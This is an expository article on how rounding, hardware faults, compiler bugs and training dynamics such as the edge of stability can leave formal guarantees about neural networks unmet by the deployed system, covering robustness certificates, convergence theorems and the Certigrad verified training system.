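# How rounding, hardware faults and training variance can invalidate formal guarantees about trained models

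## What a formal guarantee about a trained model assumes

A formal guarantee about a trained model is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, the model or its training procedure has some property. The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from an automatic search over example data. Researchers have proved that certain training methods converge, that certain networks keep the same answer when someone alters the input slightly, and that certain training procedures reveal little about any one person in the data. Most of these proofs are about a function of exact real numbers, but the system in use works with rounded numbers and runs through several layers of software on chips that occasionally make errors. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming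 Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call the difference between a verified network and the running one the implementation gap. The term also fits any other difference between the object a proof is about and the system that runs.

### One certificate, four objects

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. It receives an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and returns ten scores, one per digit. The highest score is its answer. A robustness certificate for an image x states that every image within a distance ε of x gets the same answer. With N for the network and ArgMax for the position of the highest score:

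for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, ArgMax N(x′) = ArgMax N(x).

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a network of this kind with ε = 0.3 in Euclidean distance. Within that distance, one pixel can change by about 76 of its 255 grey levels, or all 784 pixels by just under three levels each.

The proof uses the margin, which is the winning score's lead over another score. One can compute a number L from the weights, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin at x exceeds L·ε for every competing digit, then every image within ε of x gets the same answer. If L were 2, a margin of more than 0.6 would be enough. In exact arithmetic, this check certifies 95.74 per cent of the 10,000 test images.

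The theorem describes the real-valued model, which is the network as a mathematical function. Its weights are exact numbers, a sum of 784 products has the same value in any order of addition, and no number is too large or too small to represent. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and the check above is sound for this model.

The program is a separate object, written in a library such as PyTorch with numbers of limited precision. It also includes code that resizes the images and scales the pixels, so the 0.3 in the certificate refers to the scaled values. Verifiers usually read a copy translated into an exchange format, ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that nothing translates the copy back, and that most publications assume, without saying so, that a result about the copy holds for the original. ONNX is also imprecise in places. Its documentation for convolution,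 the central operation of many image networks, contains no proper mathematical definition. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists mundane errors that occur between the program and the verifier: a wrong padding convention at the image border, a wrong axis, or an export that recorded only the operations of one run and missed a branch. If the padding convention is wrong, the certificate may still be valid, but for a computation that nobody intended.

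Next, a compiler turns the program into code for a particular chip. It may merge layers, pick one of several algorithms for the same convolution, or spread one sum over many parallel units. The ONNX file doesn't specify any of these choices. Compilers also have bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that on 25 August 2025 the company deployed a change to how its Claude models select each next word or word fragment, which triggered a dormant bug in XLA:TPU, the compiler for Google's TPU chips. InfoQ (2025) reported that the bug affected requests to one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. Nobody had proved anything about that code, but a proof about the source program would have remained true while users received wrong output. Anthropic also serves Claude on several kinds of chip, each with its own compiled code.

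The physical run comes last, when one chip executes those instructions at one moment, at some temperature and after some years of wear. George and colleagues built TorchLean to state and check claims about networks inside the proof assistant Lean, but its proofs end before this point. It treats the routines that run on graphics processors as declared interfaces and does not claim to prove them correct.

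*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses f(x; θ) for the real-valued model with weights θ, and r(x; θ, E) for the deployed network, where E stands for every relevant feature of the environment (number format, hardware, software optimisations, order of operations). If the order of operations varies randomly, r returns the set of all possible outputs, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. A verifier can be sound for f but unsound for r. Szász and colleagues prove that this is true of several standard methods, and they know of no existing method that is sound when the environment behaves randomly.

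### What different guarantees are about

A robustness certificate applies to one finished network. It no longer applies if any weight changes, but it doesn't depend on how training produced the weights. Other guarantees apply to something other than a finished network.

Convergence theorems concern the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The simplest optimiser is gradient descent. Training begins with a loss J(θ), a single number for how badly the network with weights θ does on the example data. The gradient ∇J gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves the other way:

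θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇J(θₜ),

where η is the step size, or learning rate. Take a single weight with J(θ) = θ², so that the gradient is 2θ, and start at θ = 1. A step size of 0.1 leads to 0.8, then 0.64, and on towards the minimum at 0. A step size of 1 leads to −1, then 1, then −1 for ever. A step size of 1.1 leads to −1.2, then 1.44, and away. A theorem that gradient descent converges therefore always carries some condition on the loss and the step size, and it says nothing about what the resulting network will do with a given image.

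In practice, each update uses the gradient on a small batch of examples. George and colleagues write the general form as θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇J(θₜ; Bₜ), sₜ), where Bₜ is the batch and sₜ is the state the optimiser keeps from earlier steps. The starting weights, the order of the batches and some alterations of the data are random, and many networks also switch off units at random during training. A random seed is the number that starts the generator used for these choices. Two runs of the same program with the same seed make the same random choices, but the runs may still differ because the seed does not control the order in which parallel hardware adds numbers.

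A privacy guarantee applies to the distribution of training outcomes, which is the set of models a procedure could produce and their probabilities. Roughly, it means that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. Inspecting a single model cannot confirm this, because that model is only one sample from the distribution.

Other guarantees state that a circuit or program does what its specification says on every permitted input. These guarantees are strong, but only as good as the specification. Proposals for provably safe AI would extend this kind of proof to physical machines.

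The distinctions matter because a defect can break one guarantee and leave another intact. Suppose a chip flips a bit in a weight halfway through training. A robustness certificate computed later from the finished weights is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how the weights were produced. But the convergence theorem no longer describes that run, and the chip has not behaved as designed.

### Floating-point arithmetic

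Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, as a signed significand multiplied by a power of two. The number of significant bits, p, sets the precision. In the standard binary formats, the leading bit of an ordinary number's significand is always 1, so the format does not store it and p is one more than the number of stored significand bits. The machine rounds the exact result of each operation to a number the format can hold. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one such rounding, except in cases of overflow (results too large for the format) and underflow (results too close to zero). When the machine rounds to the nearest available number, u = 2⁻ᵖ.

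| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | p | Unit roundoff | First whole number it cannot hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0039 | 257 |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16,777,217 |
| float64 | 11 | 52 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format for machine learning. It has the same exponent field as float32, so it covers nearly the same range, but it keeps only two or three decimal digits of precision.

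Proofs about floating-point programs replace each exact operation with a model of the rounded one. Murray uses the standard model, in which a machine computing a basic operation x ∘ y returns (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) plus a tiny absolute error, with |δ| ≤ u. The absolute error covers results very close to zero, called subnormal numbers, where the relative bound fails. The model assumes that the machine keeps subnormal results, but some software replaces them with zero to save time. TensorFlow does this in float32, so Murray ran the test networks without TensorFlow.

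A calculation can have a small relative error in every step and a large one at the end. In float32, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. The exact sum of the first two terms, 16,777,217, lies midway between two neighbouring float32 numbers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The usual rule for ties picks the one whose last bit is 0, which is 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0. The rounding had a relative error below 6 × 10⁻⁸, within the limit for float32, but the correct result after the subtraction is only 1, so the same absolute error becomes a relative error of 100%. Computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead gives 1, because the subtraction is exact. In float64 both orders give 1, as Szász and colleagues note for the first, so the result depends on the format as well as the order.

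Networks consist largely of such sums. For a sum of n products w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, Murray's error model bounds the rounding error, apart from the tiny absolute terms, by

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

whatever the order of addition. With 784 inputs and float32 the first factor is about 0.00005. With bfloat16 at every step it is about 20, so the permitted error is twenty times the combined size of all the terms and the bound is useless. (Hardware commonly keeps the running total in float32 even when the factors are in bfloat16, partly for this reason.) Murray's certifier refuses any network in which n·u reaches 1 at some layer. It could still issue sound bounds there, but they would certify nothing.

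### Faults in the machine

Rounding is part of a chip's documented, correct behaviour, whereas a hardware fault is a departure from it. Engineers sort faults by how long they last. A transient fault occurs once and does no lasting damage, so the same calculation comes out right the next time. An intermittent fault recurs at the same place in the chip, often with changes in temperature or load. A permanent fault stays. Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *ML Accelerator Reliability*, give a typical cause for each: a particle strike for transient faults, increased electrical resistance for intermittent ones, and for permanent ones electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal of a wire. Any of the three can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, and can cause silent data corruption, which is a wrong result with no error signal.

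How long a fault lasts determines which checks can detect it. Repeating a calculation on the same chip exposes most transient faults but no permanent ones, since a bit stuck at zero will still be zero the second time. An intermittent fault can vanish during a diagnostic test and return afterwards. Deutsch and colleagues simulated training an image classifier, AlexNet, on a chip with one bit stuck at zero. Accuracy on the training data, measured with the fault present, looked normal. Accuracy on separate validation data, measured without the fault, fell steadily as training went on, whereas a fault-free run reached about 79 per cent. They guessed that the network had adapted to the faulty chip.

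The usual defence for stored data is error-correcting memory, which computes check bits from the data when it is written, stores them with it, and uses them to check for errors when the data is read. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64-bit word, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Three or more flips in the same word can go undetected or cause the memory to "correct" the wrong bit. Error-correcting memory also can't detect arithmetic errors, because if a faulty multiplier returns a wrong product, the memory computes valid check bits for that wrong product.

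### Adding up the assumptions

A guarantee depends on the assumptions in its theorem and on the trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on without proving. Murray designed a certifier that allows for rounding and used the proof assistant Rocq to check the theory behind it. The certifier that runs is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which Murray tested against reference outputs but did not prove correct. Its certificates also require that the deployed software rounds as specified in the theory and that the chip computes without errors.

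One inequality turns such a list into a bound. Let G be the guaranteed property and A₁, …, Aₙ the assumptions. The proof shows that if all the assumptions hold, G holds. Turned round: whenever G fails, at least one assumption has failed. The probability that G fails is therefore no greater than the probability that some assumption fails. For two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so the sum alone can only be too high. Repeating the step for more events gives

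P(G fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

Adams and Levine stated the general version in 1975: the uncertainty of a validly derived conclusion cannot exceed the summed uncertainties of its premises.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the certifier's code has a relevant error with probability 10⁻³, that the deployed software breaks the rounding rules with probability 10⁻⁴, and that a hardware fault changes the answer with probability 10⁻⁶. The guarantee then fails with probability at most 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.001101. Perfect hardware would lower this bound only to 0.0011, whereas halving the chance of a certifier error would lower it to 0.000601, so effort is better spent on the certifier. The three probabilities must also cover the same set of images. If 10⁻⁶ is the chance of a hardware fault per image, the bound for hardware alone reaches 1 over a million images and is useless.

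The inequality is an upper bound, and often a loose one, because an assumption can fail without harm. Most rounding errors, for example, change no classification. The inequality holds even if the failures are not independent. Only the alternative method, multiplying the assumptions' probabilities, needs independence, although Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, say that the inequality requires it. They apply both methods to part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. By either method, 95 per cent confidence in that part's conclusion requires about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven uncertain components. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures.

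The rate of hardware faults can be estimated by counting errors over many machines and many hours, but a compiler bug is either there or not, and a probability for it expresses somebody's judgement. Past frequencies are also a poor guide when someone is trying to break an assumption, because they come from conditions in which nobody was trying. An error that random inputs trigger once in a billion times occurs every time for an attacker who has found an input that triggers it, and the same attacker may break several assumptions at once. Barrett and colleagues list unknown capabilities of attackers among the doubts that a safety case has to answer. In Murray's experiments, a search at the standard distances for images that would refute the real-arithmetic certificates found none on three normally trained networks. After deliberate tampering with the weights of the digit network, the search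 refuted 24 of 9,549 certified images, and the true number may be higher because the search was not exhaustive. Neither result is the probability that rounding breaks a certificate, because that probability depends on who supplied the weights.

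## Convergence theorems for infinitely small steps, and training with finite ones

Many theorems about training describe a process that no computer carries out. In gradient flow, the idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights move continuously and always in the direction of the negative gradient:

dθ/dt = −∇J(θ).

Gradient descent takes a step of finite size, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇J(θₖ), before it computes the gradient again. This update is Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate the solution of the gradient flow equation dθ/dt = −∇J(θ), and k steps of size η cover the time kη. Theorists like gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate −‖∇J(θ)‖² along gradient flow, so it can never rise. That argument involves no step size, but the usual guarantees for gradient descent require a condition on the step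 size, and this condition fails in much ordinary training, even when every step uses all the examples (full-batch training).

### When a step is too long

A model with one weight θ and loss J(θ) = 50θ² has a gradient of 100θ and a second derivative, or curvature, of 100 everywhere. Gradient flow from θ = 1 follows θ = e^(−100t), and it converges to the minimum at 0 from any other start as well. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − 100η at every step. A step size of 0.005 halves θ each time, and 0.01 reaches the minimum in one step. With 0.03 the factor is −2, so θ goes from 1 to −2, 4, −8 and, after ten steps, 1,024, and the loss rises from 50 to about 52 million. Gradient flow brings θ down to about 0.05 in the time covered by just one of those steps.

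The border between convergence and divergence is a step size of 0.02, which is 2 divided by the curvature. In a network with many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. Its largest value is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, call this value the sharpness. On a quadratic, one sharply curved direction is enough to make gradient descent diverge. In their example with curvatures of 20 and 1, a step size of 0.09 converges and 0.11 diverges, although 0.11 would converge in the flatter direction alone.

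The descent lemma extends this to losses that are not quadratic. Suppose the curvature is at most β in every direction, at every point that the step passes through. A Taylor expansion then bounds the loss after a move d by J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·d + (β/2)‖d‖², and putting in d = −η∇J(θ) gives

J(θₖ₊₁) ≤ J(θₖ) − η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇J(θₖ)‖².

If η is below 2/β, the bracket is positive and the loss must fall unless the gradient is already zero. For the quadratic with η = 0.03, the bracket is −0.5, so the inequality allows the loss to rise from 50 to 200, as it does in the first step.

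Summing the inequality over K steps shows that the smallest squared gradient norm among those steps is at most (J(θ₀) − J_min) / (Kη(1 − ηβ/2)), where J_min is the lowest possible loss. This bound tends to zero as K grows. Many convergence theorems for non-convex losses have this form. They guarantee a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be a minimum, and they depend on β throughout.

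### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tested whether the lemma's condition holds in practice. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size and computed the sharpness during training. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. At a step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose for nearly all of training but stayed below the threshold of 600.

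At a step size of 0.01 the threshold is 200. When the sharpness reached it, the weights began to oscillate along the most sharply curved direction, each swing larger than the last, as on the quadratic. About 215 steps later the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. A run on a quadratic would have diverged, but here the loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. The paper's name for this regime is the edge of stability.

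A further experiment suggests that the step size limits the sharpness. The researchers trained with a step size of 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. They found the same pattern in eleven architectures, with two loss functions each, and in a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on text. Momentum, a common variant that keeps part of the previous step, changes the threshold but does not remove the effect.

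One could try to make the lemma apply by choosing a step size η small enough that the sharpness never reaches 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues calculated how many steps this would take for VGG, a standard image network, on the full CIFAR-10 set. They followed gradient flow with an accurate numerical solver and saw the sharpness climb from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A stable step size would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished in 329 steps at a step size of 0.16, for which the sharpness threshold is only 12.5.

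None of this contradicts the descent lemma, which applies only when its condition holds. A convergence proof built on the lemma remains true but does not cover these runs. Some published analyses conclude that full-batch training lowers the loss at every step, but it did not do so in the measured runs. That guarantee therefore failed, although the training succeeded for reasons outside the classical theory.

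Sharpness rises less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it typically drops at the end of training.

### Why the run does not diverge

The quadratic picture omits the way the curvature itself changes from place to place. Damian, Nichani and Lee showed in 2023 that the next term of the Taylor expansion supplies the missing mechanism. Let θ̄ be the centre of the swings, u the most sharply curved direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. Then

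∇J(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇J(θ̄) + xS(θ̄)u + ½x²∇S(θ̄).

The middle term produces the swings. The last term makes every gradient step also move the weights towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the swing.

A made-up loss with two variables illustrates this. Let J(x, s) = ½sx², so s is the curvature in the x direction, and let η = 0.02, which puts the threshold at 100. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.02s and lowers s by 0.01x². If x starts at 10 and s at 105, the next four steps take x to −11, 11.9, −12.5 and 12.9, and s to 104, 102.8, 101.4 and 99.8. The curvature is now below the threshold, so the swings shrink from the next step on. In a real network, ordinary training then pushes the sharpness up again, and the cycle repeats.

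With several directions swinging at once, the exact path is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore gave up on the exact path and derived an equation for its running average, which they call a central flow. The average of x is zero, so the swinging term drops out, but the average of x² is not. Call it σ². Counting time in steps, the averaged weights follow

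dθ/dt = −η [∇J(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)].

To find σ², the derivation uses the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value keeps it exactly there:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇J⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

The central flow is in effect gradient flow without the part that would raise the sharpness. When the sharpness is below the threshold, σ² is zero and the two flows are the same. When training oscillates along several directions, a matrix of variances replaces σ².

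The central flow's predictions are good. In a small image Transformer trained at a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900. From then on, gradient descent moved steadily away from gradient flow but stayed close to the central flow, which also predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. Cohen, Damian and colleagues ran similar tests on six architectures. All were small, with training sets of about 1,000 examples, because each step of a central flow requires third derivatives and a lot of computation.

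They also proved that the loss along a central flow never rises. Gradient flow has the same convenient property, but the central flow is also an idealisation, and only experiments connect it to training. Its derivation is informal, as the paper states. The central flow approximates training less accurately as the step size grows, and also with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. At very large step sizes, a real run sometimes diverges partway through training, which never happens under the central flow. So even a correct proof that the central flow converges would not guarantee that a real run does.

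Rigorous results about the edge of stability cover restricted cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function on which gradient descent reaches the edge of stability, and proved why the final sharpness is just below 2/η for starting points in a large local region. More recent theoretical work includes *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

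### The loss that finite steps follow

Another line of work keeps gradient flow and changes the loss. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used backward error analysis, an established technique in numerical analysis: find a different flow that passes, as nearly as possible, through the points that gradient descent visits. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by −η∇J + (η²/2)H∇J plus smaller terms, where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent moves them by −η∇J alone. Adding −(η/2)H∇J to the equation of the flow cancels the difference to this order. Since H∇J is half the gradient of ‖∇J‖², the corrected flow is again a gradient flow, on the modified loss

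J̃(θ) = J(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇J(θ)‖².

The error in a single step is now of order η³, compared with η² for the original loss. Finite steps therefore act like a small penalty on regions where the loss is steep, even though the training code contains no such penalty.

The quadratic with curvature 100 shows when the correction helps. At a step size of 0.001, gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.9 per step, gradient flow by 0.9048 and the modified flow by 0.9003, so the modified flow is much closer to gradient descent. At 0.03, gradient descent multiplies θ by −2, gradient flow by 0.05 and the modified flow by 0.0006. Here the correction makes the approximation worse, because no gradient flow on a single weight can cross the minimum as gradient descent does.

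Barrett and Dherin's analysis is formally valid for step sizes below CR/M. Here R is a distance from the starting weights within which the gradient is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series) and no larger than M, and C is a constant for Euler's method. They say that the exact upper limit is difficult to calculate in general, but that their experiments strongly suggest the valid range overlaps substantially with the step sizes people use.

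Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the modified flow on a small image network and judged it less favourably. Below the sharpness threshold, it was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow, which was already accurate. Beyond the threshold, where most of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent arose, neither flow followed gradient descent. Barrett and Dherin had also added the penalty to the loss deliberately and seen test accuracy improve, but this doesn't settle the matter, because an added penalty also changes the stability threshold. If it is as strong as the implicit one, the limit on sharpness falls from 2/η to about 1.24/η, and the lower sharpness could account for the improvement. For full-batch training at practical step sizes, the modified loss seems to be a correct but small correction that leaves out the larger effect, which arises beyond the threshold.

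The original and modified losses have the same global minima, so a theorem that training reaches the lowest possible loss may well hold for both. A theorem about which minimum training reaches is more likely to fail. Barrett and Dherin give the example of a model that uses only the product of its two weights, a and b. Every pair with the right product is a minimum, but from the same start, larger step sizes lead to different pairs, with a smaller a² + b². A proof that gradient flow reaches a particular solution can therefore be wrong about gradient descent, even when both fit the data perfectly.

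### Carrying a proof over to finite steps

It would be too pessimistic to conclude that results about gradient flow have no bearing on real training. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a general condition under which gradient descent stays close to gradient flow. (This is Nadav Cohen, not the Jeremy Cohen of the edge-of-stability papers.) Choose a tolerance ρ and a time T, and look at all points within ρ of the path of gradient flow up to T. Suppose that in this region the gradient is no longer than γ, no curvature exceeds β in size, and the most negative curvature is −m. A simplified form of their theorem states that, from the same starting point, gradient descent stays within ρ of gradient flow up to time T if

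η < ρm / (βγ(e^(mT) − 1)).

How useful this is depends on the exponential. With m = 1, extending T from 10 to 20 divides the permitted step size by about 22,000. For a convex loss, which has no negative curvature, the permitted step size shrinks only in proportion to 1/T, and for a strongly convex loss it does not depend on T. Neural network losses can have arbitrarily negative curvature. However, Elkabetz and Cohen showed that when gradient flow starts near zero in networks with linear or ReLU-type units, the curvature along its path becomes at most moderately negative. The bound on how negative it can be approaches zero as the network fits the data.

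From this they derived a full convergence theorem for gradient descent, with many conditions. The network must be linear, meaning that it only multiplies matrices, with one output and squared loss. The inputs must be whitened (rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and of equal size), and the labels must be scaled to match. The starting weights must be small and balanced between layers, and the function they represent must not point exactly opposite to the solution. A suitable random choice of starting weights meets this last condition with probability one. If η is also small enough, gradient descent gets as close as desired to the lowest possible loss.

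For a three-layer network with a favourable starting direction and starting matrices whose product has norm 0.2 (the largest allowed), the theorem's formula requires a step size below about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ to guarantee a final loss within 0.01 of the minimum. The guaranteed number of steps is about 6 × 10²⁵, which is too many for anyone to run. In float64, rounding would also erase such a small update to any weight of ordinary size, which is a general problem for proofs over the real numbers. The number of steps grows exponentially with depth, and an earlier result by Shamir shows that, under mild conditions, this is unavoidable for networks one unit wide.

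Elkabetz and Cohen trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits with a step size of 0.001, then repeated the runs with steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. The paths barely changed, which suggests that 0.001 was already close to the limit of infinitely small steps, although it exceeds the theorem's bound by many orders of magnitude. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that many networks track gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, but in their tests a deep linear network and the Transformer did not. No one has explained why gradient flow fits so well below this threshold. The evidence therefore supports using gradient-flow results for simple networks while the sharpness is below 2/η, as an empirical approximation that has to be checked for each network.

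### Adaptive step sizes and small batches

Most large networks are trained with step sizes that differ between weights, and each step uses only some of the examples. RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, and Adam adds momentum to this. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) extended backward error analysis to these adaptive optimisers.

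The work on central flows, published in 2025 at the machine learning conference ICLR, also covers RMSProp, but not momentum. For RMSProp, the threshold is 2 and applies to the curvature after it has been rescaled by each weight's own step size. The predictions were again good, though slightly less accurate than for gradient descent. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the term that lowers curvature from their equations, the simulated training moved into more sharply curved regions, took smaller steps and reduced the loss more slowly. RMSProp therefore benefits from low curvature that it partly creates itself. A convergence theorem that treats the curvature bound as a fixed property of the problem omits this effect.

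With small batches, each step follows the gradient of a different loss, E(θ; B) for batch B. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives the modified loss for one such step as E(θ; B) + (η/4)‖∇E(θ; B)‖², which is the full-batch formula applied to a single batch. Averaged over the batches, the added term equals the full-batch penalty plus η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients, so it also penalises weights at which the batch gradients differ. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that the method assumes the function is analytic near the current weights. The kinks in ReLU networks violate this assumption. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to networks on graphs, where the loss on one example also depends on its neighbours. The analysis still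 applies because it requires only that the training loss is a sum over examples and that the weights are updated by gradient descent.

There is much less theory for training with large steps on small batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that larger steps and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness, but that the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that can be predicted from the step size and batch size. Nobody has derived a central flow for this case, and there may be no single smooth path for the weights to oscillate around, because the batches are random.

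## A training algorithm proved correct over the real numbers

The convergence theorems above assume that the optimiser receives the right gradient. A program computes that gradient, and mistakes in the program are hard to find because noisy data, a poor choice of model or an unsuitable step size can produce the same symptoms. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) tried to eliminate these mistakes by proof. They wrote a training system called Certigrad in the proof assistant Lean. People write definitions, software and proofs in Lean, and it checks every step of each proof. They then proved that the gradients Certigrad samples are unbiased.

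### The theorem

Certigrad trains models that make random choices. It represents a model as a stochastic computation graph, in which some nodes calculate and others draw random numbers. The loss is the expected sum of the final nodes. For a graph g with weights θ and node values X, the theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)],

where bprop is backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through the graph with the chain rule, and cost adds up the final nodes. The left side is the average of what the program returns over all random draws, and the right side is the true gradient of the expected loss.

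Suppose z is a normal random number with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. A program can write z as θ + e, where e is a standard normal number, and return 2(θ + e) as an estimate of the gradient. At θ = 3, one draw may give 4.6 and another 7.1, but the average over all possible draws is 6. Selsam and colleagues also proved that rewriting a graph to replace z with θ + e is sound.

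The paper's introductory example shows how attempting a proof can expose a bug. The softplus function is log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer might code its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the correctness claim to the equation 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), whose right side is the correct derivative. This equation is false, so it cannot be proved. A test at x = 0 alone would miss the bug because both formulas give 1/2 there. In Certigrad itself, the proof exposed two errors in a faster version of backpropagation that stores intermediate results.

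The theorem assumes that the graph is well formed, that certain nodes are differentiable for all random draws, and that the integrals that define the expected values exist and permit differentiation under the integral sign. Another program tries to prove these conditions for a particular model.

Unbiasedness is a fairly weak property. It constrains only the average gradient estimate at fixed weights, so a single estimate can be arbitrarily far from that average. It does not imply that the trained model is accurate or robust, or even that training converges, since too large a step size makes training diverge even when every gradient is exact. As a practical test, Selsam and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few random numbers and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass through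 the data took 7 per cent longer. This experiment is good evidence that the system works, but its results do not follow from the theorem.

### What the proof trusts

Lean can build mathematics from first principles, but Selsam and colleagues took the standard facts about real numbers, integrals and gradients as axioms. A single false axiom would let Lean prove any statement, as in their example where someone assumes that x/x = 1 and forgets to exclude x = 0. Then 0 = 0·1 = 0·(0/0) = (0·0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their first draft deliberately left out some conditions on integrals. Restoring those conditions added two preconditions to the theorem but did not change the program.

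*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a tool for a narrower task, differentiating functions of one variable. The tool adds no axioms of its own and uses only theorems already proved in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. It returns the derivative with a proof and a condition on x under which the derivative is valid. For log(3/x), the condition is that x and 3/x are both non-zero. The tool produced certificates for all 500 randomly generated test functions, but for one of them no x could satisfy the condition, so that certificate was true but useless.

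Certigrad also trusts its random numbers. It pairs each basic distribution with a sampling procedure and assumes that the two correspond.

The largest assumptions are about how the program runs. It replaces every real number with a floating-point one, which, as Selsam and colleagues concede, "technically invalidates the specification". They also used Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, for the matrix operations, so the validity of the theorem "becomes contingent on" Eigen's operations being functionally equivalent to the ones they proved correct. The compiler and the chip must also be assumed to work correctly. They argued that numerical errors are well understood, could in principle be ruled out, and differ in kind from the algorithmic mistakes they wanted to eliminate. This position was reasonable for their small autoencoder, but it is harder to defend for large models trained in bfloat16,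 whose unit roundoff is about 65,000 times that of float32.

### Updates that disappear

Suppose a bfloat16 weight equals 1.0 and the optimiser adds 0.001 to it 1,000 times. In exact arithmetic, the weight would end at 2.0. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁷, or about 1.0078, so a result between 1 and the midpoint, about 1.0039, rounds back to 1.0. The first update gives 1.001, which rounds to 1.0, and every later update does the same. The weight is still 1.0 after 1,000 updates. Every gradient could be correct, so Certigrad's theorem could hold at each step even though training made no progress.

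The usual fix is to keep a master copy of the weights in float32. The network calculates with a 16-bit copy, but the optimiser adds each update to the master copy and then rounds the result to make a new 16-bit copy. After three updates the master weight is 1.003 and the bfloat16 copy is still 1.0. The fourth update brings the master weight to 1.004, which is past the midpoint, so the copy rounds up to 1.0078. After 1,000 updates the master weight is within 0.0001 of 2. The master copy takes four bytes per weight, and it lowers the threshold below which updates are lost but doesn't remove it. Near 1, float32 still loses any update smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

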